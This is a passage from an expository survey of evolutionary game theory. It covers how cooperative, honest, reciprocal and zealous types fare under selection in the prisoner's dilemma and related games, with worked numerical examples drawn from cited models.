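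The simulation also can't show that resilience is permanent, because it assumes that resilient cooperators never change. If a few more of them gave up each month, the other players would gradually stop cooperating earlier too, and cooperation would collapse once the share of resilient cooperators fell below about 10%. Tracking how many of the 36 still qualified as resilient each week would test whether resilience lasts.

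An even more revealing test would start similar populations at different levels of cooperation. If there is a stable level, a population that begins below it should become more cooperative, whereas slow unravelling would only make players stop cooperating earlier. Cheng and Zhao (2025), in *Fostering cooperation through continuous time experience in finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, found that people cooperated more in ordinary round-by-round games if they had first played in continuous time, where they could change their move at any moment. An experimenter could create different starting levels by giving only some groups this experience, then have all the groups play several hundred games.

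Researchers could also sort players by their past behaviour into groups with different shares of resilient cooperators. If Mao and colleagues are right, cooperation should disappear in groups below the critical share and survive in groups above it. If it instead declined in every group, only more slowly in those with more resilient cooperators, the unravelling they saw in the first week would be the start of a longer decline.

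## Whether cooperative types can survive selection

The resilient cooperators in Mao and colleagues' experiment stayed in it despite their low earnings. Outside the laboratory, types that earn less may become rarer, either because people copy those who do well or because successful parents raise more children. A theory that relies on a few honest players or conditional cooperators therefore has to explain why these types have not disappeared.

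### How preferences compete

Economists study this question with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Each person chooses by her own preferences, which may include guilt about defecting or pleasure in cooperating, but only her material payoff determines how common her type is in the next generation. A player who enjoys cooperating may be content after a partner exploits her and still leave fewer successors than he does.

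Suppose half the population is honest and the rest is strategic, with b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1. People meet at random and can't see each other's types. Honest players earn 0 on average and strategic players earn 0.75. Suppose also that each person leaves successors in proportion to this payoff plus a baseline of 2 for everything else. The honest share then falls to 42% in the next generation, to 11% after five generations and to below 1% after ten. Starting with more honest players only delays this, because strategic players earn more at every π.

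Much the same argument applies to any other type, even in a repeated game. If nobody can see a player's type and the population is large, her type affects her payoff only through her own moves. A strategic player could make the same moves, so if she chooses well, she earns at least as much. Other types can then survive only if they earn as much as she does. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, credit general versions of this result to Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007).

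### When players can see each other's preferences

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also varied the chance that a player sees what her partner wants. When nobody can see this, behaviour that survives selection must be an equilibrium of the material game, which in a single prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. When everybody can see it, surviving behaviour must give the pair the highest total payoff, which here means mutual cooperation.

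Even a small chance of seeing a partner's preferences can undermine mutual defection. Suppose a few newcomers enter a population of defectors and cooperate only when they see that their partner is another newcomer. Someone who doesn't care how the game turns out could behave this way. When two newcomers meet, each has an independent 10% chance of seeing the other's preferences, so both cooperate 1% of the time and only one does 18% of the time. With b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1, each earns 0.055 on average. They earn 0 against everyone else, as the defectors always do, so the newcomers spread. If ℓ were 2, one-sided recognition would hurt them more, and they would need to see each other's preferences more than a third of the time to spread.

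In this example a player rarely sees her partner's type, but when she does, she sees it with certainty. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that mutual defection stays stable when signals carry almost no information, however often players receive them. For signs of character like those Frank describes, occasionally being certain of a partner's type could therefore do more for cooperation than having a vague impression of every partner.

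### A worked example with moves in turn

Holdahl and Wu apply the method to a game in which one player moves first and the other responds. Each person is equally likely to move first or second. Conditional cooperators get extra satisfaction, α, from mutual cooperation, and α is large enough that, when they move second, they cooperate if the first mover did. Selfish players always defect when they move second.

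If types are visible, first movers cooperate with conditional cooperators and defect on selfish players. Whatever their share of the population, conditional cooperators then earn half a unit more than selfish players and eventually replace them.

If types are hidden, a first mover knows only the share of conditional cooperators in the population. A selfish first mover cooperates if that share is at least ℓ/(1 + ℓ), as before. A conditional cooperator needs a share of only ℓ/(1 + α + ℓ), because she values mutual cooperation more. With ℓ = 1 and α = 0.6, these thresholds are 50% and about 38%.

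| Conditional cooperators in the population | First movers who cooperate | Material payoff of conditional cooperators | Material payoff of selfish players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | Conditional cooperators only | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 60% | Everybody | 0.60 | 0.85 |

When conditional cooperators' share of the population is above 38%, they earn less than the other type and their share falls. Below that, both types defect when they move first, so they earn the same and the share stops changing. Conditional cooperators thus survive, but only at shares so low that nobody cooperates. If their taste for cooperation were stronger, with α at 2, they would keep risking cooperation as first movers until their share fell further, to 25%.

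An institution can separate the types by charging for entry to a special zone. A selfish person who got in would earn 1 when moving first and 1.5 when moving second, or 1.25 on average, so a fee of 1.25 is just enough to keep selfish people out. Conditional cooperators would pay up to 1.6, because they count their satisfaction as well as the money. But selection doesn't count it. Inside the zone they earn 1 and pay 1.25, while selfish people outside earn 0, so the zone's members are happier and leave fewer successors. (The institution shares out the fees equally, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

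The result changes if members' children pay a reduced fee. Once the discount exceeds (b − 1)/(b + 1), which is 20% here, members out-earn outsiders whenever the zone is open.

Holdahl and Wu's institution maximises the total satisfaction of the present generation, so it doesn't always keep the zone open. Once half the population are conditional cooperators, even selfish first movers cooperate if the types are mixed, whereas a zone would leave the selfish people outside it defecting on each other. In this example, the institution opens the zone when the share of conditional cooperators is below 50% or above about 83%. A share that starts at 30% therefore climbs to about half, falls when the zone closes, and climbs again when it reopens. With α above 1, the institution would keep the zone open at every share, and conditional cooperators would take over.

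A more far-sighted institution could get the same result at α = 0.6 by leaving the zone open. The discount is a weaker point of the model, because it is safe only if members' children always inherit their parents' preferences, as the model assumes. A selfish child of members would find the reduced fee well worth paying.

Institutions can also reward conduct directly. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) simulates players who can agree to a commitment before a single game and can then leave for a sure payoff. Here b is 2 and ℓ is 1. Without rewards, players commit more readily when they can leave, but hardly any cooperate afterwards. A reward of more than about 0.75 for committed players who cooperate makes conditional cooperation the most common strategy. If players who commit and then leave also qualify for the reward, some commit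 and leave to collect it.

### Partners who resemble each other

Honest players die out when they meet strategic players as often as strategic players meet each other. Relatives, neighbours and members of the same church often share values, so cooperative people may meet each other more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull measure this with an index of assortativity, σ, the chance that a member of a very rare type meets another of the same type. It is 0 under random matching and one half for siblings who each take their type from one parent at random.

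A few honest players among defectors earn σ − (1 − σ)ℓ on average, so they spread if σ is above ℓ/(1 + ℓ). A few defectors among honest players earn (1 − σ)b, so they fail to spread if σ is above (b − 1)/b. With b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1, these thresholds are one half and one third, and whichever type is common stays common if σ is between them.

Alger and Weibull allow almost any preferences to compete, and find that selection favours a particular mixture of selfishness and morality. A person with such preferences maximises

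(1 − κ) × her own payoff + κ × the payoff she would get if her partner acted as she does.

The weight κ is her degree of morality, and the stable degree equals σ. She is a strategic player at κ = 0, and at κ = 1 she does whatever would be best if everyone did it, a rule Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's categorical imperative.

With b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1, a player with κ below one third always defects, while a player with κ above one half always cooperates, which makes her an honest player. If κ is between these values, she cooperates only if she thinks her partner is likely enough to cooperate. At κ = 0.4, she must put that probability at two thirds or more. Selection can thus produce several of the types that other theories assume, depending on how often similar people meet.

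The pattern differs when ℓ is smaller than b − 1. In Alger and Weibull's example, b is 2 and ℓ is 0.5. Players with κ up to 0.25 defect, those above two thirds cooperate, and those in between choose at random, cooperating 43% of the time at κ = 0.4.

Alger and Weibull conclude that selfishness loses out in many interactions as soon as σ is positive. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, a small σ may make no difference. At σ = 0.2, with b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1, slightly moral players defect just as selfish ones do, so they earn the same. Alger and Weibull also take σ as given, and σ may be close to zero for complete strangers.

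### Reciprocators among rational players

Kreps and colleagues assumed a small chance that a player is a tit-for-tat type. In *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, Guttman (1996) lets selection determine that chance. Rational players and tit-for-tat types compete in a game of known length, and both survive. Rational players are therefore right to suspect that a partner might play tit-for-tat, and this suspicion leads them to cooperate too.

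A later model, from Guttman's *Repeated interaction and the evolution of preferences for reciprocity* (2003), defines the types by their preferences. Reciprocators prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner, while opportunists maximise material payoffs. In the only evolutionary equilibrium, reciprocators cooperate throughout their careers and opportunists cooperate until the last stage.

Opportunists gain from that last defection, so reciprocators need an offsetting advantage to survive, though the gap can be small. Suppose a ten-round game has equal numbers of each type, with b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1, and everyone cooperates for nine rounds. Reciprocators then average 9 and opportunists 9.75. One extra round of mutual cooperation, perhaps with a partner who has heard good things about them, would more than close the gap for reciprocators. Guttman's 1996 model predicts more cooperation where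 people move house less often, which would fit such an advantage, since neighbours who stay put learn more about each other.

These models partly address the complaint that a theorist can get any outcome by picking the right type. Selection determines how common the cooperative type is, but the theorist still chooses which types compete. A player committed to regular exploitation, like Row in the three-round cycle, might do well against those types.

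Small groups offer another way for hidden reciprocators to survive. One more reciprocator has no effect on how others behave in a large population, but in a group of ten she noticeably raises the chance that a kind act is rewarded. Group members who adjust to their experience therefore become kinder, including to her. *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model* shows that people who reward kindness can invade a selfish population in this way. It also shows that rewarders can create the conditions for people who punish unkindness to spread, and these punishers may then displace both the rewarders and the selfish.

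### Variation that selection doesn't remove

Types that earn less can survive selection if mutation or mistakes keep producing them. *Variation in behaviour promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (McNamara, Barta and Houston, 2004) shows that the resulting variation can change which behaviour does best.

In the model, each player inherits a number n, cooperates for n rounds and then defects. The first defection by either player ends the game. In each round, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each player 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. These payoffs don't convert exactly to the usual scale, because a round of mutual defection is worth more than a round that never takes place.

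If every partner has n = 5, the best reply is 4, which earns 17 instead of 16. This is the usual reason for unravelling. If instead half the partners have n = 2 and half have n = 8, the average is still 5, but a player with n = 4 earns 6 from the first group and 17 from the second, or 11.5 on average. With n = 7 she earns 6 and 26, or 16 on average, which is the most she can get. Raising n from 4 to 7 doesn't lower her payoff against partners who defect early, because their defection ends the game in round three either way, and it raises her payoff against those who keep cooperating.

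In the simulations, a child usually has the same n as its parent, but occasionally has one more or one less. Below a critical mutation rate, the population hardly cooperates. Above it, cooperation becomes common, even if everyone initially defects in round one. Selection then favours players who cooperate for longer than average, and mutation keeps supplying some who don't. The critical rate is lower when the game contributes less to a player's total success, because less successful types then take longer to disappear. It hardly depends on the maximum number of rounds, as long as there are more than two.

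This works only if partners stay together. Cooperation did not evolve when players met a new partner every round, because a long run of cooperation no longer identified a partner worth keeping. The later *Variation and the response to variation* (2010) adds that variation makes it worthwhile to monitor people and choose among them, which penalises uncooperative individuals and gives others a reason to protect their reputations.

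The model resembles the simulation by Mao and colleagues, in which a fixed minority of resilient cooperators kept the others from defecting earlier and earlier. In the model, the unusually cooperative players don't have to be a fixed group, but the result depends on a steady enough supply of them.

### Unconditional cooperators in fixed numbers

Other models keep the number of honest players constant to study what everyone else does. Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, calls these honest players zealous cooperators. The rest of the population are ordinary players, who copy others instead of working out their best move. They mostly copy high earners when selection is strong and copy almost at random when it is weak.

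Masuda sets ℓ = 0, so exploitation leaves a cooperator no worse off than mutual defection does. Let y be the number of zealots per ordinary player and w the strength of selection, from 0 to 1. All ordinary players end up cooperating if

b ≤ 1 + y/w.

With five zealots for every 100 ordinary players and w = 0.1, this holds for b up to 1.5. At w = 1, only 10% of ordinary players cooperate when b is 1.5. Zealots influence the others because they can be copied but never copy anyone. Their cooperation doesn't make cooperating more profitable for others, so the result doesn't contradict the proof that strategic players ignore honest ones.

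Experiments can test how well people fit this description. Masuda cites one in which subjects failed to imitate the most successful player about 30% of the time, but notes that such experiments are evidence against very weak selection.

In *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, Cardillo and Masuda (2019) let exploitation lower a player's payoff. A player compares her payoff with another player's and copies him with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more he earns and β is the strength of selection. Their equation gives the following results for b = 1.5, ℓ = 1 and 20 zealots per 100 ordinary players.

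| Strength of selection, β | Chance of copying someone who earns 0.5 more | Ordinary players who cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | Almost none |
| 1 | 62% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 100% |

In well-mixed populations that follow this copying rule, cooperation rises gradually as the share of zealots grows. Cardillo and Masuda find that on networks where a few players have very many contacts, cooperation rises sharply once zealots exceed about a quarter of the population. That finding depends on adding up a player's payoffs from all contacts, which makes well-connected players look especially successful.

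*Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (2013) points out that even one zealot, who always cooperates, eventually brings everyone in a finite population to cooperate. Universal defection is never permanent because somebody can always copy the zealot, so chance eventually produces universal cooperation, which then lasts. With strong selection in a large population, however, this may take too long to matter in practice.

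Cardillo and Masuda find that zealots can also make ordinary players less cooperative in the hawk-dove game, where a player facing a defector does better by cooperating than by defecting. Suppose b is 1.5 and a cooperator gets 0.5 from a defector. Cooperating and defecting then have equal payoffs when half of all players cooperate. If 20% of the population are zealots, only 37.5% of the others need to cooperate to reach that level, and if half are zealots, none need to. Zealots don't have this effect in the prisoner's dilemma under strong selection, because ordinary players defect with or without them.

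Honest players, who cooperate even after a partner defects, can endanger cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by making defection more profitable. In a population of grim players with no defectors, an honest player earns the same as everyone else, so selection doesn't prevent honest players from becoming more common by chance. In a ten-round game with b = 1.5, a player who always defects earns 15 from an honest partner and 1.5 from a grim one, while the other players earn 10 from each other. Defectors can therefore invade once honest players make up more than about 63% of the population.

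*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) examines two ways to deal with defectors who exploit unconditional cooperators, in a game where players can see each other's strategies and decide whether to share. Conditional cooperators can refuse to share with unconditional ones, which keeps the latter rare but punishes the most generous people in the population. They can instead refuse to share with anyone who exploits an unconditional cooperator, which protects the generous if enough players do this relative to the number of people a defector could exploit.

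Helpers who benefit only cooperators avoid the problem, because they give nothing to defectors. *Stochastic dynamics of the prisoner's dilemma with cooperation facilitators* (2012) shows that, with enough of these helpers, cooperation is likely to take over a large population that starts with similar numbers of cooperators and defectors. *Discriminatory or Samaritan -- which AI is needed for humanity?* (2023) compares helping everyone with helping only cooperators, using artificial agents in a human population that plays one-shot games. Agents that help everyone produce more cooperation when selection is weak, because people then copy what they see, and a constant example of cooperation matters more than who benefits from it. When selection is strong, agents that help only cooperators produce more cooperation.

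All these models assume that the zealots are immune to selection, and Masuda says they would not evolve on their own in such a game. *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) describes a way for unconditional cooperators to survive without that immunity, though in games played by groups. Players who exploit cooperators only partially can coexist with unconditional cooperators, and together the two types keep out players who always defect. Including partial exploiters slightly reduced cooperation in small groups where conditional cooperators could already sustain it, but allowed cooperation to persist over a much wider range of group sizes.
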